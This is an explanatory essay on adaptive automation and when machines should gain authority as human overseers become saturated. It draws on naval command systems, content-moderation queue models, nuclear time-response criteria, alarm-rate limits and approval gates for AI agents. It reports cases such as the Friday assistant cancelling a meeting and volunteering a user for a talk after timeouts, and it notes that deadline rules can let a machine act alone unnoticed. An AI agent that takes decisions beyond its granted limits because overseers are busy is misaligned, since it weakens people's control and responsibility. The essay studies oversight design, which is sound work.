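# When should an AI system take more authority because its human overseers are saturated?

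## What saturation is and what passes to the machine

Adaptive automation means moving work between people and machines while the work is going on. In one form, a machine handles a stream of decisions and people check some of them. When the people fall behind, the machine may do more without approval. Engineers developed the idea for aircraft cockpits in the 1970s, and naval researchers later took it up for warships. The same problem now faces companies whose staff must approve what AI systems do.

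Content moderation is a simple example. A classifier gives each new post a verdict and a score for how likely that verdict is to be wrong, and posts with high scores wait for a human reviewer. Once more than fifty posts are waiting, the platform lets the classifier's verdicts on new posts stand without review until the reviewer catches up.

The reviewer here is an overseer, a person who must approve, veto or correct what a machine does. Overseers are saturated when decisions reach them faster than they can make them properly. Authority is what a machine may do without a person's prior consent, and the classifier gains some when the queue passes fifty posts. A trigger is a rule like this one, which changes who holds authority when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The hand-back is the return of authority over the posts to the reviewer when the queue shrinks.

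Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, simulated a graded form of this rule, with no single limit. Ten posts arrive per minute, and five reviewers each clear 1.2 per minute, or six in total. (The paper gives the total as 7.5, but both figures are below ten.) The score a post needs to reach a reviewer rises as the queue grows, so the classifier alone decides some posts that a person would have checked on a quiet day.

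### When overseers are saturated

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) makes one part of the definition precise. It defines ρ as the rate at which decisions arrive, multiplied by the average human time each one takes and divided by the human time available. If ρ is one or more, work arrives at least as fast as people can process it and waits grow without bound. If every post in the simulation went to a person, ρ would be 10/6, about 1.67, and the queue would lengthen by four posts a minute, or 240 an hour. Waits also rise steeply well before ρ reaches one. The average wait in the model grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1 when people are busy half the time, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent.

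The word "properly" in the definition means that saturation concerns the quality of review as well as its speed, and a count of waiting items can miss a drop in quality. Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers stay perfectly accurate however long the queue gets, but in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a congested reviewer who weighs errors against delay lets more low-risk and middling AI output through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. People also tend to scrutinise less as they answer many similar requests, which researchers call approval fatigue, so a queue may be short because the reviewer has stopped reading the requests.

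### Four levels of authority

Authority comes in degrees. De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* describes a Dutch design with four levels. Each aircraft or vessel near the ship appears on the crew's screens as a track, which the crew must label friendly, neutral or hostile, or give a provisional label such as suspect. The machine continuously works out its own label for every track, whether or not an officer is looking at it, and stores that label separately from the officer's. Changing the level therefore changes whose label the ship uses without affecting the machine's calculations.

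Suppose an officer has labelled an aircraft neutral. The aircraft then leaves its air lane and descends toward the ship, and the machine's label changes to suspect.

| Level | What the machine does | Label in force if the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its own label if the officer asks for it | Neutral |
| Consent | Compares the two labels and alerts the officer to the difference | Neutral |
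| Veto | Puts its own label into force and tells the officer, who can reverse it | Suspect |
| System | Puts its own label into force without an alert | Suspect |

At the consent level, the machine only flags a disagreement, and the officer still decides. Authority, in the sense defined above, passes to the machine at the veto level, because from that level on the machine's answer stands if the officer says nothing. The design divides tracks between officer and machine separately for each task, so a ship can use different levels for different tasks. For example, a crew could let the machine label distant airliners while keeping every decision to fire for itself.

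Other scales separate human from machine authority less clearly. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) set out eight levels for crews who supervise uncrewed boats. At the fourth, the machine proposes actions and the officer picks one, but if the officer doesn't choose within a preset time, the machine carries out its own proposal. They class the officer as "in the loop" at this level. That is fair when the officer has time to answer, but a saturated officer will keep missing the deadline, so the machine ends up acting alone without anyone having moved it to a higher level. The scheme, which is still a concept, lets designers lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution", but one definition of that mode also allows the machine to act when a visible countdown expires, so the lock may not prevent this.

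### Load triggers and deadline triggers

A load trigger responds to a measure of the overseers' workload or performance. The Dutch design counts the tracks around the ship, giving extra weight to unknown, suspect and hostile ones because they take the most thought. To gauge how the officer is coping, it also measures how many of the officer's labels now differ from the machine's and how long the officer takes to respond to alerts. When the load is too high, the machine takes over the work that the officer can give up with the least harm to his or her grasp of the situation, and it returns that work when the load falls. De Greef and Arciszewski call this global aiding.

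A deadline trigger responds to an outside event that leaves too little time for a person to act. They call the result local aiding because it concerns one object or task. At sea, the time left usually translates into range. For example, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in thirty seconds. The trigger fires if the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance, or has not identified a track by the time it crosses the identification safety range.

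Both triggers move work from a person to a machine, so they are easy to confuse, but a deadline trigger is not evidence of saturation. As de Greef and Arciszewski point out, the officer in such a case is not overloaded. The officer may have been looking elsewhere, or may be putting off a decision with grave consequences. The trigger fires at the same range whether the officer has two tracks or forty. An investigator can learn from the record of its firings how often time ran short, but almost nothing about how busy the crew was.

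### Rouse's adaptive aiding, and who makes the switch

*Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) gives two accounts of where the idea came from. Peter Hancock credits the engineer William Rouse with first raising it systematically, while Raja Parasuraman traces it to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. Workload was already the trigger in Rouse's early work. *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (Chu and Rouse, 1979) proposed a computer as a backup decision maker that would accept responsibility when the human's workload became excessive and relinquish it when the workload became acceptable.

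Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, tried this out with eight engineering students and a simulated Boeing 707. Events in six aircraft subsystems, such as engines, fuel and navigation, demanded attention while the student flew the aircraft or watched the autopilot fly it. The computer kept a weighted count of the events that were waiting:

N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c₆n₆

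Here n is the number of events waiting in a subsystem and c is that subsystem's priority. The computer turned on when N rose above one threshold and turned off when N fell below a lower one, so that control wouldn't flip back and forth. The right upper threshold depended on the pilot's other work. In their simulations, it was seven when events were rare and the autopilot was flying, and one when events were frequent and the pilot was flying by hand.

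Events waited less when the computer helped, and less still when the threshold dropped as the student took manual control. A simulator experiment with student pilots is weak evidence about airline crews, but it did show that a simple count of waiting events could control when the computer helped.

Researchers now call automation adaptive when the machine makes the switch, as in Chu and Rouse's design, and adaptable when the person does. Rouse gave the main argument for adaptive automation in 1988, in a passage that Prinzel quotes at length in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003). He argued that the aid will probably have to start the change because the person who needs it already has too much to do. De Greef and Arciszewski agree that an overloaded officer would very likely neglect the extra task of asking for help. A colleague could ask on the officer's behalf,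 but would probably need some independent measure of the officer's workload.

The main objection concerns responsibility. Prinzel also quotes the aviation researchers Charles Billings and David Woods, who warned in 1994 that self-adapting automation was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to take responsibility for flight safety. Rouse's point about spare time doesn't answer this objection, because a pilot who is too busy to ask for help is still responsible for the flight. Chu and Rouse partly addressed it. Their computer flashed a symbol for up to four seconds before it took a task, so that the pilot could claim the task first, and the pilot could override any of its decisions. A pilot who is already behind may not see the symbol in time, which would weaken this protection.

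### Where authority can go

Giving the machine more authority is only one possible response to saturation. Authority can also return to a person, or the activity can stop, so that nobody needs the authority.

Escalation means sending a decision to a person instead of letting the machine make it, and a busy team may get more of it. When the classifier in Wang and Rachev's simulation becomes less reliable, a post needs a lower score to go to human review at any given queue length, so reviewers see posts that the classifier would otherwise have settled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal architecture for AI agents in which a flood of escalations narrows what the agent may do or triggers a requirement for a second approver. A second approver means more work for people who may already have too much, so requiring one makes most sense where the flood itself looks suspicious.

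*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone could still easily undo the action. If that window is two minutes and the wait is ten, review comes too late, even if the queue is stable and every item is eventually reviewed. The designer can then add reviewers, escalate earlier, or block the action, but the framework does not include the option of letting the agent proceed alone.

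Whether stopping is safe depends on the activity. A payment or a software release can usually wait an hour, but for a crew facing an incoming missile, doing nothing may be the worst choice.

### What the triggers measure in four fields

Few of the triggers in service measure the overseers at all. Most presume saturation from some other quantity.

In naval air defence, a crew can authorise a combat system in advance to fire on threats that meet set criteria. The trigger is based on the threat, chiefly its range and speed. Researchers have also studied triggers based on operators' workload for naval command centres. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency effect of 60 per cent from a realistic trial with only eight officers.

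AI agents that run commands or edit files often work behind an approval gate, which pauses risky actions until a person answers. An ordinary gate estimates the risk of each action but doesn't account for how many requests the person has already answered. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, proposes a gate that accounts for both, but has tested it only on a simulated reviewer. Such a gate is needed because oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

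On a power grid, a protection relay opens a circuit breaker when an electrical quantity crosses a set value. One common type measures the frequency of the alternating current, which drops when demand exceeds generation, and disconnects some customers before the drop can spread. It acts faster than an operator could read the alarm and respond.

Stock exchanges halt trading when a share price or an index moves too far from a reference value. The halt gives people time to think, and no machine takes over the traders' decisions while it lasts.

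Designers of relays and trading halts judged in advance that people could not respond well enough in the time available. The mechanisms do not measure whether this is true on a given day, so the threshold is the same whether the people on duty are idle or swamped.

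## Deciding whether saturation justifies more machine authority

The main objection to giving a machine more authority when its overseers are saturated is that their saturation does not show that the machine can do the work. Both may even fail at once, because a new kind of post that floods the reviewers may also be one that the classifier was not trained on.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a failure of this sort. The authors' research group at the University of Southern California gave each member a software assistant, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday left some decisions to its user. At first it waited indefinitely for an answer, which wasted the time of colleagues who turned up to meetings. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself if the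 user did not reply within five minutes. When the limit expired, one user's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another user's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. The users' silence was a sign that they were busy or away and had no bearing on which decision was right.

If the objection holds, a machine should gain authority only on its own record, and a long queue of approval requests does not show that the machine is reliable. An international group of AI researchers, companies and government bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 took the same view of how AI agents should gain authority. The group accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and it recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, so that the agent earns autonomy rather than receiving it by default.

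Leaving a decision with saturated people also does harm. A post that incites violence can spread for hours while it waits for review, and a reviewer with four hundred posts to clear may approve it at a glance. It is therefore fair to compare the machine's decision with what saturated people would actually do, which may be to decide late, carelessly or not at all. Saturation lowers the standard that the machine has to beat, but judging whether the machine beats it still requires knowing how often the machine is wrong.

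### The cost rule

Wang and Rachev turn this comparison into a formula. In their model of content moderation, each new post has a risk score s between 0 and 1. If the classifier's verdict stands, the platform bears the expected cost of an error, c(s, θ), where θ stands for how unreliable the classifier currently is. The queue stays at its present length q, and the platform expects future costs of V(q, θ). If the post goes to a person, the platform pays for the review, c_h, and the queue grows by one, so that expected future costs become V(q + 1, θ). Escalation is the cheaper choice when

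c(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The platform should escalate a post when the expected cost of automating the decision is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of lengthening the queue. The queue cost, shown in square brackets, arises mostly because one more post delays the posts behind it. Since the expected cost of automating always rises with a post's risk, the rule reduces to one threshold score for each combination of queue length and classifier state. Posts that score at or above the threshold go to a person. An operator could calculate the thresholds in advance and store them in a table.

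In Wang and Rachev's example, an error on a post with score s costs 50s² on average while the classifier is working normally, and a review costs 2. If lengthening the queue cost nothing, review would be worthwhile when 50s² is at least 2, or at scores of 0.20 and above. If one more post in the queue adds six minutes of waiting in total, at the example's price of 0.5 a minute, the queue cost is 3. Review is then worthwhile only when 50s² is at least 5, so the threshold rises to 0.32. If the classifier then becomes less reliable and the average cost of its errors doubles to 100s², the threshold falls to 0.22.

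| State of the classifier | Queue cost | Bar for review | Posts per minute sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| Normal | 3 | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| Error costs doubled | 3 | 0.22 | 6.0 |

The last column assumes that ten posts arrive each minute and that their risk scores follow the paper's distribution. The five reviewers can clear six posts a minute, and a bar of 0.20 sends them more than that. As the queue lengthens, each additional post becomes a greater burden, so the bar rises until fewer posts reach the reviewers than they can clear, which keeps the queue from growing without limit.

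Backlog thus lowers the bar for giving the machine more authority while unreliability raises it, and the two often occur together. A breaking news story can bring in more posts and make them harder to classify. Even with a steady flow of posts, a less reliable classifier sends more of them to people, which lengthens the queue. A trigger that responds only to the queue would give the machine more authority just as it was becoming less reliable.

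The bar does not always fall when the classifier deteriorates. In the example, the expected cost of automating a post with a score of 0.32 rises from 5 to 10. If the cost of lengthening the queue also rose from 3 to 8, because the platform expected a flood of escalations, the bar would stay where it was. Wang and Rachev prove that the bar never rises if the expected cost of automating goes up by at least as much as the queue cost. They require this at every score, including zero, where doubling the cost of an error does not change the expected cost. Their own example therefore meets the assumption only if the queue cost does not rise. The bar still fell in their simulation, so the assumption is stricter than it needs to be, but a designer should still check which way the bar moves.

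### The safety cap

If the queue is long enough, the cost rule could let the machine decide almost everything. A safety cap prevents this by fixing the highest level of risk that the machine may handle alone, however long the queue. Wang and Rachev set the cap as high as it can go while keeping the expected cost of the machine's errors within a tolerance that the organisation chooses. The cap therefore has to come down when the machine becomes less reliable.

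Setting the cap also requires evidence of how often the machine errs at each score and how much harm those errors do, neither of which can be inferred from the length of the queue.

Every post above the cap needs a person, which gives the reviewers a minimum workload. The risk scores in the example follow a Beta(2, 5) distribution, in which most posts have low scores and a few have high ones. The share of posts that score above x is

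(1 − x)⁵(1 + 5x)

With a cap of 0.30, 42 per cent of posts, or about 4.2 a minute, must go to people, which five reviewers can manage. With a cap of 0.20, the share rises to 66 per cent, or 6.6 posts a minute. That exceeds the reviewers' capacity of six a minute, so the backlog grows by about 33 posts an hour. The paper's misprinted capacity of 7.5 would make this cap look feasible. The lowest cap that five reviewers can sustain is slightly above 0.22, and even at 0.25 they would be busy 89 per cent of the time.

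The long-run average workload has to fit within the reviewers' capacity. In the simulation, the classifier works normally for 20 minutes on average and then becomes unreliable for five, so it is unreliable a fifth of the time. If the cap is 0.30 in normal periods and 0.20 in unreliable ones, the average workload is about 4.7 posts a minute, which is low enough for the reviewers to clear the backlog from unreliable periods during normal ones. Wang and Rachev prove that if the average exceeds capacity, no rule for moving the bar can help. Either the queue grows without limit or the machine handles posts above the cap.

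### How much the simulation supports the rule

Wang and Rachev simulated 10,000 minutes of moderation under three rules. One used a fixed bar, one adjusted the bar to the queue alone, and one adjusted it to both the queue and the classifier's reliability.

| Rule | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bar | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
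| Adjusts to the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full rule cost 55 per cent less than the fixed bar, and adjusting to the queue alone achieved nearly all of that saving. Adjusting to reliability as well saved little more but cut the rate of severe errors by almost half. An organisation that cares most about its worst mistakes would give that reduction more weight than the total cost does.

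But the comparison with the fixed bar is doubtful. According to the paper's text, the fixed bar builds up "massive queues" when many posts arrive at once, but its average queue in the results is 0.22 posts, by far the shortest of the three. A queue that short suggests the fixed bar was very high and few posts reached a person, which would also explain why severe errors were so common. Wang and Rachev report that they searched for the best fixed bar, but a bar of 0.30 would have sent 4.2 posts a minute to people and kept the queue stable. The 55 per cent saving therefore probably overstates what a moving bar gains over a well-chosen fixed one.

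Because the model assumes perfect reviewers, the cost rule has no term for their mistakes. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, drop this assumption and let human accuracy fall as people receive more cases. For each possible number of referrals, their method estimates how much the expected cost of each case would fall if a person with that workload decided it. The machine refers the cases with the largest expected reductions and picks the number of referrals that gives the lowest total cost. They tested the method with people labeling objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile under time pressure. The method did significantly better than a policy that used the general accuracy of people and machine but not the machine's observations of each object.

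### Alternatives to a handover

The cost rule considers only whether the machine should decide each post now or a person should decide it later, but designers have other options. When the cap requires more review than people can do, Wang and Rachev recommend hiring more reviewers or reducing arrivals. Reviewers can also handle similar cases in batches, or the activity can stop until they catch up. The table applies each option to the cap of 0.20, which sends 6.6 posts a minute to people who can clear six.

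| Alternative | A change that would be enough | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | A sixth reviewer, who raises capacity to 7.2 a minute | Hiring and training take longer than a surge lasts, unless someone is on call |
| Slower arrivals | Eight new posts a minute instead of ten, of which 5.2 need review | Some users have to wait or go elsewhere |
| Batching | Cutting the average review from 50 seconds to 42, which raises capacity to 7.1 a minute | One mistake can affect a whole batch |
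| Stopping | Holding back at least 33 posts an hour | Harmless posts wait too |

All of these options keep the riskier decisions with people, which is well worth adding one reviewer. The case for handing authority to the system is strongest when none of the options can take effect in time, as with an incoming missile.

Whether saturation justifies a handover also depends on how often the trigger fires. A surge that comes twice a year may justify a temporary handover, but if the trigger fires every afternoon, the platform has too few reviewers for its own cap. The handover then hides a staffing decision that nobody has to defend openly.

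### Time available and time required

Some decisions are limited by the time a single event allows, regardless of how many others are waiting. A US standard, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set a time test for deciding whether a nuclear plant's designers could rely on operators for a safety action or had to automate it or redesign the system. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

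The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives its reviewers detailed guidance on this question in *Standard Review Plan, 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016). The applicant first calculates the time available from how the plant would behave after a fault, then estimates the time required by adding up what the operators must do, such as acknowledging an alarm, diagnosing the fault, choosing a procedure and walking to a valve. The estimate must assume the smallest crew that the plant's rules allow.

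The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that the applicant can justify. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible error. Suppose a fault leaves the crew 40 minutes to act, they need 15, and recovering from the worst such error would take another 10. The 25-minute margin meets this standard, but NRC staff look more closely at margins below about 30 minutes because small errors in the estimates could then reverse the conclusion. People who did not make the original estimate check it, and crews later perform the actions in real time on a plant simulator. If the crews cannot perform them successfully, the guidance is that "automation should be considered".

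Watching real crews attempt the task in a simulator is a stricter test of whether people can cope than counting alarms or waiting items. But it happens at the design stage, as with relays, and the central objection still applies, because a crew's failure in the simulator is no evidence that an automatic system would succeed.

The NRC made that further comparison when it considered whether to require more automation in existing plants. The NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful period just after an accident begins and once in 1,000 later on. It put the cost of the change at $72 million. Although these figures made the machine a hundred times more reliable than a person under stress, the NRC closed the issue in 2000 without any new requirement. Its staff concluded that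 better training, plant-specific simulators, improved emergency procedures and safety examinations of each plant had dealt with the concern. The failure rates were assumptions, and the analysts warned that their measure of value for money could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. Still, the case shows that a machine's much greater reliability may not justify giving it more authority if people can improve.

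### Inagaki's takeoff model

The division of authority between person and machine can also change within a single decision. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) analyses an airliner that loses an engine as it accelerates along the runway. The pilot must either stop, or continue the takeoff and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below the takeoff decision speed, V1, and to continue at or above it.

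The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and a pilot who is unsure may hesitate. Inagaki included these possibilities in a probability model and compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides.

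Whether the pilot or the computer should have authority depends on the aircraft's speed. Far below V1, the pilot should have it. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki had proved the general result within the model in 2000, showing that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

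The pilot's judgement becomes less valuable as the aircraft speeds up, while the computer's ability to judge engines stays the same. At low speed the pilot has time to question an alert, but near V1 a pilot who pauses to question it may start braking too late to stop on the runway. This is the best answer to the objection that we learn nothing about the machine from its overseer's saturation. A machine with known and unchanging faults can go from the worse choice to the better one within seconds, provided that someone has worked out its error rate beforehand.

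Inagaki also considered changing the cockpit display instead of handing over authority. Current displays show "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out from the speed whether to stop or continue. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step, and according to the model, this change is necessary if the pilot is to keep authority throughout. In experiments that Inagaki, Takae and Moray reported in 1999, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority did. This test strengthens the case for a handover because the researchers tried helping the person first.

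How much authority to transfer depends on the aim. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The work finished soonest when the machine gave the operator a short time to veto each action before carrying it out, but the operator's workload was lowest when the machine acted first and reported afterwards. A designer who wants to relieve saturated operators might therefore give the machine more authority than speed alone would justify.

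### Waiting, taking over and buying time

Unlike takeoff, many decisions leave time to ask the human again. After the failures with Friday's five-minute limit, Scerri and colleagues replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that end as soon as someone makes the decision. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides alone. D stands for an action that allows more time to decide, such as postponing a meeting. In a longer strategy, Friday might ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, wait again and only then decide.

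The expected value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to reply at each moment, and how much waiting costs. If the quality of the decisions does not change over time, the value of giving a person until time T and then letting the agent decide is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until then. The integral covers the cases in which the human replies in time, and the second term covers those in which the agent has to decide.

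Scerri and colleagues conclude from this that the agent should take control back when the expected loss from further waiting is greater than the quality lost by deciding without the user. Suppose that the user's decision is worth ten points and Friday's is worth one, that each minute of waiting loses half a point, and that the user takes five minutes to reply on average. Further waiting would lose 2.5 points on average, while deciding alone would lose nine, so Friday should wait. If Friday's decision were worth eight points, deciding alone would lose only two, so Friday should decide at once.

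If the chance of a reply and the harm from each further minute of waiting both stay the same, this comparison comes out the same after an hour as it did at the start, so the time already spent waiting is no reason to take over. A time limit makes sense when waiting becomes more harmful, for instance once colleagues have gathered in the meeting room, or when a long silence makes a reply less likely. The researchers estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at their desks and an hour when Friday contacted them on a handheld device. The quality of users' decisions ranged from about equal to Friday's to ten times better. The five-minute limit worked well when the two were about equal and badly when the user's decision was much better, which is what had happened in practice.

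Postponing a meeting to give the user time to reply is most useful when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The delay is unnecessary if the user is about to answer, and it achieves nothing if the user will not answer at all. Repeated delays also inconvenience the other participants. An early version of Friday ignored this and once postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. In the new model, each further delay to the same meeting could carry a larger penalty than the last.

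The revised system ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to ask, wait or act. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible, but the users were a single research group that included the system's designers, and only meetings and presentations were at stake. Some users wanted more say over the calculation, so the researchers let them forbid Friday from taking particular actions or require it to take them. Like a safety cap, these constraints hold no matter how much trouble waiting causes.

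Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend transfer-of-control strategies for current AI agents. The agent would also have to model uncertainty about what its tools will do, whether an action can be undone, what permissions it has and whether a person is available. They caution that an agent cannot ask whenever it is in doubt, because escalation does not work if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to decide. They also hold that giving an agent more autonomy does not remove the need to respect the limits the user has chosen. A user's unavailability may therefore justify letting an agent stop waiting and act within those limits, but not go beyond them.

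## Measuring whether overseers are saturated

Wang and Rachev's cost rule measures the reviewers' load only by the length of the queue. Software can count a queue exactly, but the count does not show that overseers are saturated when they answer every request on time and answer badly.

De Greef and Arciszewski (2007), in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, distinguish the demands of a task from the person's performance and from the workload the person feels. When demands rise, people can try harder and keep their performance steady for a while, so measures of performance may respond only when the extra effort no longer suffices. Measures of demand respond earlier, but they do not account for how tired or skilled the person is.

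### Queue length and time occupied

A queue grows only once people have begun to fall behind, so it is a late sign of saturation. It can also grow because people lack information. The Dutch naval software distinguishes these cases. A track is "pending" until the officer has had time to look at it, and "unknown" if there is too little data to identify it. De Greef and Arciszewski explain that many pending tracks suggest the officer is short of time, while many unknown ones suggest a shortage of data. Giving the machine more authority may not help much with unknown tracks, because the machine lacks the same data.

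A simple count also treats every item as equal work. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* describes this weakness in air traffic control, where planners limit how many aircraft may enter a block of airspace each hour. An aircraft counts once whether it stays for one minute or twenty, and whether it flies level or descends through other traffic. Planners allow for this with a buffer, so if controllers can safely handle 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic, planners might set the limit at 38 when traffic comes in waves.

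Adding up the time each item takes avoids part of this problem. Under a common rule, people should be busy for no more than 70 to 80 per cent of the available time. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, treats 70 per cent, or 42 minutes of recorded work in an hour, as overload when it simulates how much traffic a controller can handle. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work the simulator cannot record as separate events, such as watching the radar screen. Analysts settled on 70 per cent by adjusting the simulator's logic alongside real-time simulations.

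The figure therefore depends on what the simulator records as work. At an ICAO (2025) workshop, an anonymous participant wrote that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60 per cent and the American aviation authority uses 90. That is thin evidence, but regardless of it, a designer who copies the number should also copy the method of counting. Queueing theory gives a more general reason to leave a margin. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait is nearly four times as long when people are busy 90 per cent of the time as when they are busy 70 per cent.

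The share of time a reviewer is busy has to be averaged over some period, and a long period can hide short overloads. A reviewer who is fully busy for ten minutes and half busy for the next fifty averages 58 per cent for the hour. Software can also miss time spent thinking, since a reviewer puzzling over a hard case may not touch the keyboard.

### Alarm limits in process control

Operators of refineries, chemical plants and pipelines watch automatic equipment and step in when an alarm sounds. Their industries have published limits on how many alarms one person should receive. The International Society of Automation, or ISA, issued its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The other main source is a guide known as EEMUA 191, from an association of engineering companies, which first appeared in 1999 and reached its fourth edition with EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE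 Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their figures:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

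The target for the average alarm rate is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the plant respond before taking the next one. That assumption does not support the limit for the worst ten minutes, which leaves only a minute for each alarm.

Experiments suggest that people can keep up with that rate for a while. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) compared response times at different alarm rates in a simulated pipeline control room. Results at twenty alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from those at every lower rate, and the researchers recommended no more than one alarm a minute. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that the participants were students and that their responses did not slow at ten alarms or fewer.

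In a follow-up, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. They spent about 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. A queue is expected at the highest rate because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each need about 780 seconds of work in every 600, so ρ is about 1.3. At the lowest rate, the alarms need about 285 seconds of work, so ρ is about 0.5.

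The published limits therefore look conservative for trained people who do nothing but answer alarms. Real operators also adjust the plant, talk to colleagues and keep records, and Chemical Processing cautions that an alarm rate means little without an assumption about this other work. An emergency can also last much longer than the test. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales.

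The experiments also showed that performance in calm periods is a poor measure of a person's capacity. Professionals and students performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at twenty the professionals were about twice as fast. A designer who sets a threshold from records of quiet shifts could get it badly wrong.

Many workplaces exceed the limits on ordinary days. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of six alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, eight in power and nine in petrochemicals. At an average of nine, a trigger set to the flood threshold would fire often, and it would tend to stay on because a flood ends only when the rate drops below five.

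Some of these alarms need no decision. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, analysed engine-room alarms on 11 ships and found that none stayed within the limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes; the worst reached 4,691. On one cruise ship, the treatment plant for the spa pool alone produced 97,215 alarms in a year. An engineer said the crew sometimes took turns sitting and muting them.

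Irrelevant alarms still use up attention. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton had people pick out target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of a stream. How well they did depended on the speed of the stream but not on the share of targets. A high alarm rate is thus a reason for concern even if most of the alarms are trivial, but the obvious remedy is to fix the alarms, which is easier than giving a machine more authority. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes a large cruise ship where work on the ten most frequent alarms cut the total by 21 per cent in a week.

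Software can measure an alarm rate within minutes, but most organisations use alarm-rate limits to review control-room design and staffing. American pipeline regulations (eCFR) require companies to check at least once a year that controllers' other activity leaves them enough time to analyse and react to alarms. A yearly check can show that a control room needs more staff, but it is too infrequent to trigger a transfer of authority to an AI system.

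### Response times and errors

Overloaded people usually take longer to respond. De Greef and Arciszewski tried to turn this delay into a trigger for giving the machine more authority, based on recordings of Dutch warfare officers at a simulated workstation. The software alerted an officer only when it had new evidence that conflicted with the officer's view of a track, and it timed how long the officer took to acknowledge the alert. One officer averaged 32.9 seconds over three scenarios, with a standard error of 3 seconds. The trigger would activate when a response took longer than 35.9 seconds, the mean plus one standard error.

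Signals were scarce in the recordings. One scenario of about 25 minutes had only 21, and at one point more than seven minutes passed between signals, during which the trigger would have had no new evidence about the officer.

The threshold was also too easy to cross. A standard error measures the uncertainty in the officer's average, and single responses vary much more widely than the average does. Seven of the 21 responses exceeded the threshold, even though data from the same scenario had helped to set it. Averaging several responses would prevent many false triggers, but with so few signals it could delay a justified trigger by many minutes.

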